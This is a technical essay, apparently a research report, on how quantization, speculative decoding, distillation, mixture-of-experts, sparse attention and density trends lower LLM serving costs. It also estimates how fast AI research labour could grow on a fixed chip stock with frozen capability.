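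Results at 4 and 3 bits depend on the model and the quantization method. The table shows the change in average accuracy on reasoning tasks, in percentage points, when only the weights are quantized. Liu and colleagues compared two methods. The Qwen3 results come from *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026), which compared three to five methods.

| Model | Study | 4-bit weights | 3-bit weights |
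|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Liu and colleagues | −2.1 to −1.4 | −16.6 to −10.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | Liu and colleagues | −1.8 to −0.8 | −4.8 to −3.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | Lian and colleagues | −11.3 to +0.7 | −26.8 to −5.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | Lian and colleagues | −0.7 to +2.5 | −10.4 to −0.1 |

Plain rounding caused the 11.3-point loss, and the more careful methods kept the same model within 2 points of its original score at 4 bits. The apparent gains are probably noise, since Lian and colleagues used 100 questions from most benchmarks and only 30 from AIME.

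Losses on hard problems are larger than the averages suggest. When Liu and colleagues reduced the weights, activations and cache of the 32-billion-parameter model to 4 bits, it lost nothing on primary-school mathematics, 1.4 points on MATH-500 and 4.2 on AIME. With 3-bit weights, the AIME score of QwQ-32B, a model trained with reinforcement learning, fell by 15 points, compared with 10 for a distilled model of the same size. Both results suggest that reducing precision would do more harm in research labour, which would involve hard problems and probably models trained with reinforcement learning.

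Quantization can also hurt performance on long inputs. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested five models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and on long written answers. The two 8-bit methods lowered scores by less than one point on average, while three 4-bit methods lowered them by 1.8, 2.7 and 6.9 points. With the worst of these, Llama 3.1 70B's score fell 59 points on a multilingual test of finding facts in long texts, while Qwen 2.5 72B's rose 0.6 points. A provider therefore can't assume that a method that works for one model will work for another.

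Quantization can also make models generate more tokens. Lian and colleagues found that 4-bit versions of Qwen3 30B made with the more careful methods generated 4% to 14% more reasoning tokens. With 3-bit weights, Qwen3 4B generated almost four times as many tokens under two of the methods. If quantization cuts the cost per token by a factor of f but raises the number of tokens by a fraction g, the cost per answer falls only by a factor of f/(1 + g).

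In one test, this cancelled the whole speed gain. Lian and colleagues found that 4-bit weights sped up token generation by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4, far below the theoretical factor of 4, presumably because reading weights is only part of the work. Qwen3 4B took 292 seconds to finish a set of reasoning problems with 4-bit weights, compared with 285 seconds with 16-bit weights.

Liu and colleagues had earlier found no such lengthening at 4 bits. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, agree with them about 4-bit weights and found much longer answers only under harsher quantization. Both teams relied mostly on the same family of distilled models, while Lian and colleagues used Qwen3 models, which may explain the difference. All three studies found that reasoning gets longer at 3 bits.

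Lotfi and colleagues also found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 3-bit weights failed 265 of 500 mathematics problems, up from 72. In 52% of those failures, it had found the right answer and then abandoned it, compared with 26% at 16 bits. Making words such as "wait" and "but" less likely shortened the reasoning by 12% to 23% on average across their models, usually with no loss of accuracy.

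Repairs of this kind won't fix everything. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) finds that quantized models also make more basic mistakes in concepts and calculation, often early in a solution. Training helps more. For Qwen3 4B with 3-bit weights, Lian and colleagues raised average accuracy from 28% to 65% just by using mathematical reasoning instead of Wikipedia text to adjust the rounding. Quantization-aware training reached 68%, compared with 73% for the 16-bit model.

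Agents that use tools show a similar pattern. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 55.9% of multi-step tool tasks at 16 bits, 54.1% at 4 bits and 47.3% at 3 bits. If failed attempts must be rerun, the cost per success rises by 3% at 4 bits and 18% at 3 bits, before counting the extra tokens. Going from 4 bits to 3 saves at most a quarter of the memory traffic for weights, so in this case most of the saving would disappear.

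### Which gains multiply

The savings from two techniques multiply only if each still relieves the bottleneck when the other is already in use. The table uses Erdil's formula to estimate the cost per million tokens for the 70-billion-parameter model, assuming short prompts, free drafts with a = 0.8 and k = 4, and no overhead.

| Technique | 1 user | 64 users | 295 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights and arithmetic | $23.20 | $0.36 | $0.08 |
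| 8-bit weights and arithmetic | $11.60 | $0.18 | $0.04 |
| 4-bit weights, 16-bit arithmetic | $5.80 | $0.09 | $0.08 |
| Speculative decoding at 16 bits | $6.90 | $0.12 | $0.12 |
| 4-bit weights and speculative decoding | $1.70 | $0.12 | $0.12 |

For one user, 4-bit weights save a factor of 4 and speculative decoding saves a factor of 3.4, which multiply to about 13. In *Beneath the Tokens*, Sah (2026) ran a small Gemma 4 model with 4-bit weights for one user at a time. Two-token drafts still made it 1.9 to 2.2 times faster, which supports multiplying the two savings. Each check produced about 2.4 to 2.6 tokens, but the time spent drafting and checking reduced the gain. The report has one author and has not been peer reviewed, but its speed-up is in line with the earlier ones.

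With 64 users, 4-bit weights and speculative decoding each cut the cost by a factor of 3 to 4 on their own. Adding speculative decoding to 4-bit weights, however, raises the cost from $0.09 to $0.12, because the extra arithmetic is then the bottleneck. With 295 users, 4-bit weights save nothing and speculative decoding makes tokens about 50% more expensive. Only the 8-bit option in the table halves the cost at every batch size, because it reduces both memory traffic and arithmetic.

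Reducing only the weights to 4 bits saves less on long texts, because the chips must also read a large cache. With 64 users and 8,000 tokens each, they read 140 GB of weights and 168 GB of cache at every step, so 4-bit weights alone save a factor of 1.5. A provider who also stores the cache in 4 bits gets the full factor of 4, and Liu and colleagues found that this lowered the accuracy of their 14- and 32-billion-parameter models by less than a point. Speculative decoding keeps its full factor of 3.4 at 16 bits, because the chips read the cache only once for the whole check. AI researchers would often work with long texts, so the technique could be worth more to them than the table suggests.

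Many of these gains are available only once. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory for weights by at most a factor of 4, and a provider that already uses 8 bits can gain at most a factor of 2 by going to 4. Even 1-bit weights, if they worked, would cut memory by only another factor of 4. Similarly, a provider that has already filled its batches can't get that gain again.

Providers had not used up these gains by mid-2025. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost per parameter had fallen relatively little among high-scoring models, and concluded that conventional techniques could still improve them. The table suggests by how much. A provider that goes from 64 users at 16 bits to full batches and 8-bit arithmetic cuts its cost from $0.36 to $0.04, a factor of about 9. If these techniques alone improved efficiency by a factor of 3 a year, the gains would run out in two years. Chips that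 can do 4-bit arithmetic might double the total gain, if the models stay accurate enough, but at the same rate this would add only about eight months.

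## Matching a model with a smaller or sparser one

A provider that has got all the savings it can from batching and quantization can still cut costs by replacing the model. In the example with eight H100 chips, a 70-billion-parameter model costs $0.36 per million tokens with 64 users. A 7-billion-parameter model with the same score would cost under $0.04, and the same serving techniques would work on it. But the score is often the only evidence that the new model is as capable as the old one.

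### Learning from a stronger model

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training on ordinary text uses only the token that actually came next. Distillation trains a small "student" model to match the whole probability distribution of a larger "teacher", as *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) explains. If the teacher gives "therefore" 60%, "so" 30% and "banana" almost nothing, the student learns from a single position that "therefore" and "so" would both fit and "banana" would not.

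The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in two forms. If p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x and q(x) the student's, they are

forward KL = Σ p(x) ln(p(x) / q(x))

reverse KL = Σ q(x) ln(q(x) / p(x))

Forward and reverse KL divergence are both zero when the teacher's and student's distributions are the same. Forward KL is large when the student gives too little probability to something the teacher would write, and reverse KL is large when the student writes something the teacher wouldn't. In an invented example, the teacher has two good ways to continue a proof, A and B, and almost never writes a muddled continuation, C.

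| | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | | |
| Student 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Student 2 | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Student 1 does better on forward KL even though it writes nonsense a third of the time. Student 2, which nearly always writes something sensible but almost never uses method B, does better on reverse KL. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* notes that developers generally prefer reverse KL for language models because it discourages output the teacher would find unlikely. A student like the second one might match its teacher's exam score while using a narrower range of approaches, which could be a real loss in research.

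A simpler method is to have the teacher write out its reasoning and train the student on that text. DeepSeek did this in January 2025 with about 800,000 examples, most of them from its reasoning model R1. It reported these scores:

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 671 billion, 37 billion active | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
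| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The students all scored lower than R1, so they reduced the cost of lower levels of capability but not of R1's level. The smallest student did about as well on GPQA Diamond as GPT-4 had in 2023, although it writes much longer answers.

The 32-billion-parameter student is a dense model, so it needs almost as much arithmetic per token as R1, which uses only 37 billion of its parameters at a time. But the student takes up about a twentieth of the memory. DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model without training it on R1's outputs, and that model scored only 47% on AIME. At this size, copying a strong model's reasoning therefore worked much better than reinforcement learning alone.

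A student that learns only from its teacher's text gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. One odd token can take it somewhere the teacher's examples never went, and further errors follow. On-policy distillation reduces this problem by training the student on its own attempts, according to *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026). It works like this:

1. The student writes an attempt at a problem.
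2. The teacher reads the attempt and computes the probability it would have given to each token.
3. Each token gets a reward of ln(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability for it and q the student's.
4. Training makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely.

If the student gave a token a 30% probability and the teacher would have given it 60%, the reward is 0.69. If the student gave it 20% and the teacher 1%, the reward is −3.0. This method grades every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning often gives one grade for a whole solution. The teacher only has to read the student's attempt, which takes much less compute than writing one.

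*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes versions of on-policy distillation that compare the two models on the whole vocabulary, on the one token the student chose, or on the student's few most likely tokens. The last version greatly reduces the cost of querying the teacher while still comparing several tokens. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a setup with multiple teachers, each specialising in one field, and a routing rule that sends each question to the right one.

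In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team compared two ways of improving an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already learned from its teachers' text and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 hours of chip time. On-policy distillation, starting from the same model, raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. If a freeze left strong models available as teachers, developers could therefore produce good small models with fairly little compute.

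### Using part of a model for each token

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of the large blocks in a dense model with many smaller blocks called experts. A small component called the router scores the experts in a layer for each token, sends the token to the few with the highest scores, and combines their outputs. Small 4, a model from the French company Mistral, has 128 experts and uses four of them for each token. Only 6 billion of its 119 billion parameters are active for each token.

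For each token, the model uses four of its 128 experts, or about 3%, but 6 billion of its 119 billion parameters, or 5%. The difference comes from parts such as attention, which process every token. If s billion parameters are always active and e billion are in the experts, then s + e = 119 and s + e/32 = 6. So about 2.4 billion parameters are always active, and the four chosen experts contribute about 3.6 billion.

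Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active, according to Mistral (2026). Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026) reported that the documentation for October's preview version listed 49 billion active parameters. Large 4 thus needs about a twentieth of the arithmetic per token of a dense model of the same size, but just as much memory for its weights. At 16 bits each, the weights take up 2.1 TB, which would fill 27 H100 chips and leave almost no room for the users' caches.

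The saving also depends on the batch size. For a single user, the chips read only the experts that the router picks, but different users' tokens go to different experts. If 64 tokens spread at random over Small 4's experts, the share of experts in use is

1 − (1 − 4/128)⁶⁴ ≈ 87%

The chips then read most of the weights at every step, almost as if the model were dense. In Erdil's formula for how long a writing step takes, the memory term depends on total parameters and the arithmetic term on active ones. The batch size at which the two terms are equal is therefore multiplied by the ratio of total to active parameters. For Large 4 at 16 bits, it rises from about 295 requests to about 6,000.

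With a batch that large and short prompts, Large 4's tokens would cost about $0.06 per million at the earlier rental prices, compared with $1.20 for a dense model of the same size. A large population of AI researchers could supply 6,000 requests at once. But if each request had 8,000 tokens of text and the cache took as much space per token as Llama 3 70B's, the caches would need nearly 16 TB of memory.

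A dense model with 1.05 trillion parameters would probably also score higher than Large 4, so the saving at an equal score is less than twentyfold. Using market data for GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models made up much of the open-weight frontier at moderate and high costs, while dense models were cheaper at the lowest scores. These dense models stopped improving at about 60%.

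Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an expert needs a certain minimum size to be useful, so dividing up a small model doesn't help. Routing tokens and moving them between chips also takes time, which matters more in small-scale use. They caution that the sparse models in their data are often newer and may have better training data or methods, so the gap may not be due to sparsity.

### Reading part of the text

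Mixture of experts does little to reduce the cost of attention on long texts. In the Llama 3 70B example, reading the cache of a 50,000-token text adds $2.72 per million tokens generated, about 34 times the cost of everything else in a full batch.

Sparse attention reads only some of the earlier tokens. DeepSeek introduced one such design in September 2025 with an experimental model, V3.2-Exp. A small component, the indexer, scores every earlier token for its relevance to the current one, and the main attention then reads only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. The same limit in the Llama example would cut the added cost from $2.72 to $0.11, not counting the indexer.

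The indexer still checks every earlier token, so its total work grows with the square of the text's length, but it does far less work per token than full attention. The model also keeps its whole cache in memory, since it might need any earlier token later. The design therefore makes long texts faster to process but doesn't free memory to serve more users at once.

DeepSeek made V3.2-Exp by training an existing model further to use sparse attention, and reported that its benchmark scores stayed about the same. It cut its API prices by more than half the day it released the model. Because the model's size and scores had barely changed, this is one of the clearer cases of an efficiency gain leading to a lower price. The price cut still matches the efficiency gain only loosely, since it also applied to short prompts, where sparse attention saves nothing.

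### How fast the required size falls

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how quickly smaller models catch up with larger ones. They define a model's "capability density" as

density = N̂ / N

where N is the number of parameters it has and N̂ is the number that a reference model would need for the same score. A 4-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

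To estimate N̂, they trained small reference models of 5 million to 800 million parameters and fitted the equation

L = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β)

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the correct answers to test questions, D is the number of training tokens, and a, b, α and β are constants. They then used larger open-weight models to fit an S-shaped curve relating loss to benchmark score. This let them work backwards from any new model's score to the size of a reference model, trained on one trillion tokens, that would get the same score.

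A 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, by a team that included Tsinghua University researchers, found that the highest density among 29 open-weight models doubled every 3.3 months, or grew about 12-fold a year. MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released four months after Mistral 7B, matched or beat it with about a third of the parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the doubling time as about 3.5 months, or 10.8-fold growth a year.

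For dense models, the cost per token would then fall roughly tenfold a year, much faster than the factor of 3 that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for efficiency. Part of the reason is that the densing law concerns base models, which haven't yet been trained to reason at length, so it leaves out the extra tokens that reasoning models generate.

The density estimates also extrapolate a long way. The largest reference model had 800 million parameters and trained on at most 48 billion tokens, but Xiao and colleagues use the curve to judge models many times larger, against a standard of one trillion tokens. A developer can raise a small model's density by training it for longer than the reference model, which saves money for whoever runs the model but doesn't mean that training has become more efficient.

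Xiao and colleagues measured density with five public benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval, and acknowledge that its growth rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models. They also found that density grew 50% faster after the release of ChatGPT, which brought a lot of money and effort into the field. If effort drives the growth rate, that rate could change considerably during a pause.

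They report that distilled and pruned models (pruning removes parameters from a finished model) usually have a lower density than the originals. For example, a distilled model with a tenth of the parameters and half the density would have only a twentieth of the original's effective size. This seems to contradict the idea that distillation drives the decline, but the finding dates from 2024 and is about base models. The R1 and Qwen3 results show that distillation works well for teaching small models to reason, which happens at a later stage of training.

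The trend towards smaller models continued in 2026. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about new models, notes that Artificial Analysis ranked the July version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 304 billion parameters, above MiniMax M3, with 428 billion. V4 Flash cost about three cents per task on Artificial Analysis's index. Its file is 167 GB, or 4.4 bits per parameter, so DeepSeek combined a smaller model with low precision.

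### Training computation is a different cost

Many published estimates of algorithmic progress concern the computation needed to train a model, not to run it. Training a dense model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and running it takes about 2N operations per token. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 14 trillion need the same training computation, but the smaller one needs a tenth as much computation per token to run. A developer expecting heavy use may therefore use more computation in training to get a smaller model.

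Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise separates software progress in inference from progress in training. In the best-known estimate for training, from 2024, Ho and colleagues found that the computation needed to reach a given performance fell by a factor of about 3 a year from 2012 to 2023. Their data cover only pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training.

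*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that look almost the same: Epoch AI's estimate that training computation halves every eight months, a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the threefold annual gain from Gundlach and colleagues. The similarity does little to confirm them, because the Epoch AI figure is about training and the Gundlach figure about running models.

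A December 2025 analysis found much faster progress in training. For each of a series of scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, it tracked the least computation anyone had used to train a model that good, using data from March 2023 to September 2025. The required computation fell by a factor of 16 a year at the median score and by 57 in a weighted average. The factor ranged from about 2 a year at a score of 50 to about 30,000 at a score of 45. The author's overall estimate was a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

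These rates measure how quickly a later developer can match a score that someone else has already reached. The later developer knows the score is achievable and can train on the earlier model's output. Such catching up is the relevant kind of progress when capability is held fixed, but the estimate still doesn't measure the cost of running a model.

One example in the analysis is Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it on most tests with about a tenth of the training computation. It has about 3 billion active parameters, compared with 72 billion for the older model. Yet it cost more to use, because hosts charged a similar price per token and it generated many more tokens.

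Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that the high rates came mainly from two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods. The author removed both models and got factors of 44 and 16 instead of 57 and 16. Shah agreed that he had been wrong about this, but still thought the results varied too much for the method to be reliable.

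He also gave reasons to think the estimate was too high. Developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, test questions leak into training data, and newer models reason for longer, which moves part of the cost from training to inference. The first two reasons apply equally to estimates of running costs. He still thought a factor of 3 was too low for catch-up, and he forecast a factor of about 13 for the following year, fairly close to the author's 20.

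### Whether equal scores mean equal ability

Epoch AI's warning about brittle distilled models is one reason to doubt that equal scores mean equal ability. A model's training data may also have included the questions, or the developer may have trained the model heavily on similar ones. The best check is to compare models on questions their developers couldn't have seen.

In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks that it had chosen in advance. According to DeepSeek's own results, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI judged it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

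| Benchmark | Access | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | public | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| OTIS Mock AIME 2025 | public | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified | public | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| PortBench | private | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | semi-private | 63% | 46% | not available |

V4 Pro nearly matched Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond and beat it on mathematics, but scored 16 points lower on PortBench, where a model has to rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. PortBench is the closest of these tests to real software work. On CAISI's overall scale, Opus 4.6 had about three times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. If Opus 4.6 solved 60% of a set of tasks, V4 Pro would solve about 33% of them.

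In the comparison with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper American model, the two models scored within three points of each other on two public tests, GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified, and on the private PortBench. A match on two or three public tests can therefore carry over to a private one, though it doesn't always.

Contamination is only one possible explanation for the gap with Opus. PortBench may require skills that GPQA Diamond doesn't, and CAISI limited how many tokens each model could use, which might lower the score of a model that needs more. V4 Pro is also a very large model, so the results are weak evidence of how brittle small distilled models are. CAISI has a national interest in comparisons with Chinese models, but it chose the tests in advance, which reduces the room for bias.

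Measured price declines depend heavily on which older model the new one is judged to match. Suppose a new model costs a third as much as the older model it matches. If the older model came out two months earlier, the implied annual price decline is a factor of 3⁶, or 729. If it came out eight months earlier, the factor is 3^1.5, or about 5. CAISI found that V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini on tasks both models solved. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, at prices from before DeepSeek's 75% cut in May.

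A later assessment by CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. Cheap models catch up on broad sets of tests, but some months later than on the most favourable benchmarks.

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its Intelligence Index because the best models had nearly reached the maximum score. It also gave more weight to private questions to prevent gaming. In October, it announced a version of the index built mostly on private datasets (Artificial Analysis, 2026). These changes should make future comparisons more trustworthy, but scores from different versions can't be joined into one price series unless someone reruns the old models on the new version.

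### How small a model can get

The densing law can't hold indefinitely. If capability per parameter kept doubling every 3.5 months, a score that needs a trillion parameters today would need fewer than 50 in ten years. Long before then, a model would have too few parameters to store the knowledge required for that score.

Li argues that a model can work out the answer to an arithmetic problem but has to store facts it can't work out, such as the year an obscure museum opened. Even if the model can guess the era, storing the exact year takes about 9 bits. Earlier experiments found that models store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a billion such dates would need about 2 to 4.5 billion parameters.

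Li tested whether newer models store facts more efficiently by writing 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity and putting them to models of known size. If factual knowledge followed the densing law, the score of models of a given size would rise by 1.29 percentage points a month. Among 100 open-weight models, it rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Since the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of size, the central estimate implies that knowledge per parameter doubles about every three years, and the top of the interval implies that it doubles about every 14 months.

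The study is a single-author preprint, and its filtering of questions could have hidden some progress. Li dropped any question that a less capable reference model got right and a more capable one got wrong. If the less capable model was sometimes newer and smaller, this would have removed evidence of better storage. Still, the result is so far below the densing law's prediction that the filtering seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

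A system that can search the internet or a library doesn't need to memorise everything. Li cites research in which looking up rare facts works where a model's memory fails. Researchers would presumably have search tools, but a researcher who has never heard of a relevant result may not think to look for it. A small model with a search engine may therefore still be a worse researcher than a large one.

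The limit is also less strict for sparse models. In Li's data, total parameters explain 67% of the variation in mixture-of-experts models' factual knowledge, compared with 41% for active parameters. A model can therefore store many facts in experts that it seldom uses, which takes memory but little arithmetic. The copies running on one group of chips share the same weights, so the memory needed for facts doesn't grow with the number of copies.

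The arithmetic for each copy depends on the number of active parameters, whose minimum is harder to estimate. In Xiao and colleagues' fitted equation, more training data shrinks only the second term, so the loss never falls below aN^(−α). Reaching a given loss L therefore takes more than (a/L)^(1/α) parameters, however long the model trains. Better data and designs can lower that minimum by changing the constants, but nobody knows by how much.

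If active parameters fell at the densing law's rate of 10.8-fold a year, the available sizes would quickly run out. Going from Mistral Large 4's 52 billion to Mistral Small 4's 6 billion would take 11 months. After another year, the same capability would have to fit into about 550 million active parameters, fewer than in the largest of the small reference models that Xiao and colleagues trained.

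## How fast research labour could grow at frozen capability

Suppose a company or government has a fixed stock of chips, keeps its best AI systems from becoming more capable, and puts them to work on research. The labour available at any moment is

labour = chips running the systems × work per chip

Efficiency, the work done per chip, rises when engineers find ways to do the same task in less chip time. Each year, labour grows by the growth factor of the chip stock multiplied by that of efficiency, so if the stock is fixed, labour grows only as fast as efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency grows about 3-fold a year, and they consider this rate central to how far AI labour can grow once the supply of computation is fixed. The table applies several rates of efficiency growth to 1,000 copies.

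| Growth factor per year | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 9,000 | 27,000 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 25,000 | 125,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3, with 2.25 times as many chips each year | 6,750 | 45,600 | 308,000 |

The last row uses a projection of how fast the world's stock of AI chips will grow through 2027. The projection comes from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which was written for the AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2027. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the total stock would eventually grow at about the same rate.

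The rows for 2 and 3 are the most relevant to someone who owns chips. The row for 5 is optimistic but possible, given how uncertain the estimate of 3 is. The rows for 5 and 10 apply to a buyer with a fixed budget who rents at market prices, because that buyer also gains from cheaper hardware and lower markups. Gundlach and colleagues found this range for prices.

The buyer's rates apply only to a small buyer, though, because a thinner markup lowers the price without adding chips. A government that tried to buy a large share of the world's AI labour would push up the price, and total supply would still grow only as fast as chips and efficiency allowed. A programme on the scale Kokotajlo describes should therefore plan with the owner's rates even if it rents everything.

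Most of the labour also comes late. At 3-fold growth a year, the population would do about 1,800 copy-years of work in the first year, 5,500 in the second and 16,400 in the third, so a two-year pause would yield less than a third of the labour of a three-year one. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* asks why customers would adopt a service now if a cheaper and better one is months away, and a buyer of research labour could likewise save the budget for later. But a chip owner can't store chip time, and research that builds on earlier results has to start early.

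### How many workers a stock of chips could run

The starting number of 1,000 is arbitrary. In Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated that OpenAI's chips could run about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

The calculation began with the number of tokens OpenAI could produce in a day. The company had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for inference, enough for 10 to 100 trillion GPT-5 tokens. An estimate based on traffic was about 20 trillion, assuming around 4 billion ChatGPT messages of 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for other software that uses the models. The median estimate was 19 trillion.

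Converting tokens to workers is harder. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI's output would equal that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for METR software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, a day's work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's output equals that of 2.4 to 24 million people. Denain and colleagues combined the two methods to get 7 million. They note that a third method, dividing OpenAI's computation by an estimate of the human brain's, gives only about 100,000.

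All of this applies only to tasks that GPT-5 could do, and it is a snapshot that doesn't estimate future efficiency. But the supply of labour could grow even without efficiency gains. Only about 44% of OpenAI's computing power went to inference, so if a freeze ended training and the company moved every chip to running models, the supply would immediately grow 2.3-fold. That equals about nine months of progress at 3-fold a year.

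Dean's forecast assumes efficiency gains. In it, the leading AI company runs 300,000 copies of its model for research in early 2027 and 600,000 by the end of the year, using 6% of its computation. (The figure in the forecast's summary is about a million.) Over the same period, the model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion, which Dean attributes to distillation and to AI systems speeding up research.

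Even without those gains, the 2.5-fold growth in chips assigned to the copies during the year could account for the whole doubling in their number. The copies also speed up from 230 to 430 tokens a second, so total output rises 3.7-fold. Output per chip rises only 1.5-fold although the model is a fifth of the size, presumably because running copies faster uses the chips less efficiently. In the forecast, the systems also progress from superhuman coders to superintelligence, so it can't serve as a projection for frozen capability.

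Dean's 300,000 copies run at about 20 times human speed, so they are equivalent to 6 million people by thinking speed. Epoch AI's figure is 80 million on a similar amount of computing power. Much of the gap comes from model size. Denain and colleagues assume GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion parameters per token, at most a thirtieth of Dean's 10 trillion.

*Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025), the notes behind a later update to AI 2027's forecast, includes an Epoch AI figure of 2.5- to 2.8-fold a year. Although this is close to 3, it is a figure for training computation, so it does not support the row for 3.

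Other estimates give only a number of copies. *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate of about 300,000 copies of GPT-4, each writing 10 words a second, and Amodei's claim that a developer could run "millions of instances" of a model by around 2027. Both assume that the developer runs the model on the chips that trained it. More recently, Jason Li estimated that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once with frontier models, or billions with efficient open models, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. The open models are generally less capable than the frontier ones. If they were equally capable, switching to them would increase the number of agents as much as years of efficiency gains.

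### Whether the rate lasts

The table assumes a constant rate, but in Gundlach and colleagues' data on GPQA Diamond, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. On AIME, a model that cost $0.10 to run on the benchmark could match the score of a $1.00 model from about three months earlier, a much faster price decline than their average for that benchmark.

Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of reaching a given score falls more slowly as the score ages, which gives a way to estimate the effect on the supply of labour. The cost falls by 66% a quarter for a new score and 32% a quarter two years later, with an average of 47%. In natural logs, these falls are 1.08, 0.39 and 0.63, so the decline starts at 1.7 times its average pace and slows to 0.6 times. If efficiency gains slowed in the same proportion, an average gain of 3-fold a year would mean about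 6.5-fold a year at a new level of capability and 1.9-fold at a two-year-old one.

If capability were frozen at a brand-new level and the growth rate stopped slowing after the second year, 1,000 copies would become about 25,000 after three years. That is close to the 27,000 in the table, but by then the population would be growing by less than twofold a year. If the level were already two years old at the start, there would be only about 7,400 copies after three years. A planner who freezes the newest systems therefore shouldn't assume that the first year's growth rate will last a decade.

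This calculation could overstate the early gains for an owner of chips if part of the early fall in prices is only a shrinking premium on new capabilities. But Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell faster at higher scores among open-weight models too. Hosts of those models can't charge much of a premium, so some of the rapid early fall probably reflects real efficiency gains.

The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond barely fell between May and December 2024, from $0.13 to $0.12 per million tokens. The score's age can't explain this, because GPT-4's score on MMLU is exactly as old, and the price of matching it fell 12-fold in Epoch AI's data, from $2.19 in late May 2024 to $0.18 in February 2025. GPT-3's score on MMLU is even older, and the price of matching it still fell from $0.20 to $0.07 in the ten months to October 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year.

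A better explanation is that developers had little reason to price models below $0.10 per million tokens. The model that set the $0.13 price scored 39% on GPQA Diamond, while the one that set the $0.12 price scored 53%. Efficiency kept improving, but customers got a better model for about the same money instead of a lower price. Few people paying $0.12 would rather pay $0.06 than get a smarter model.

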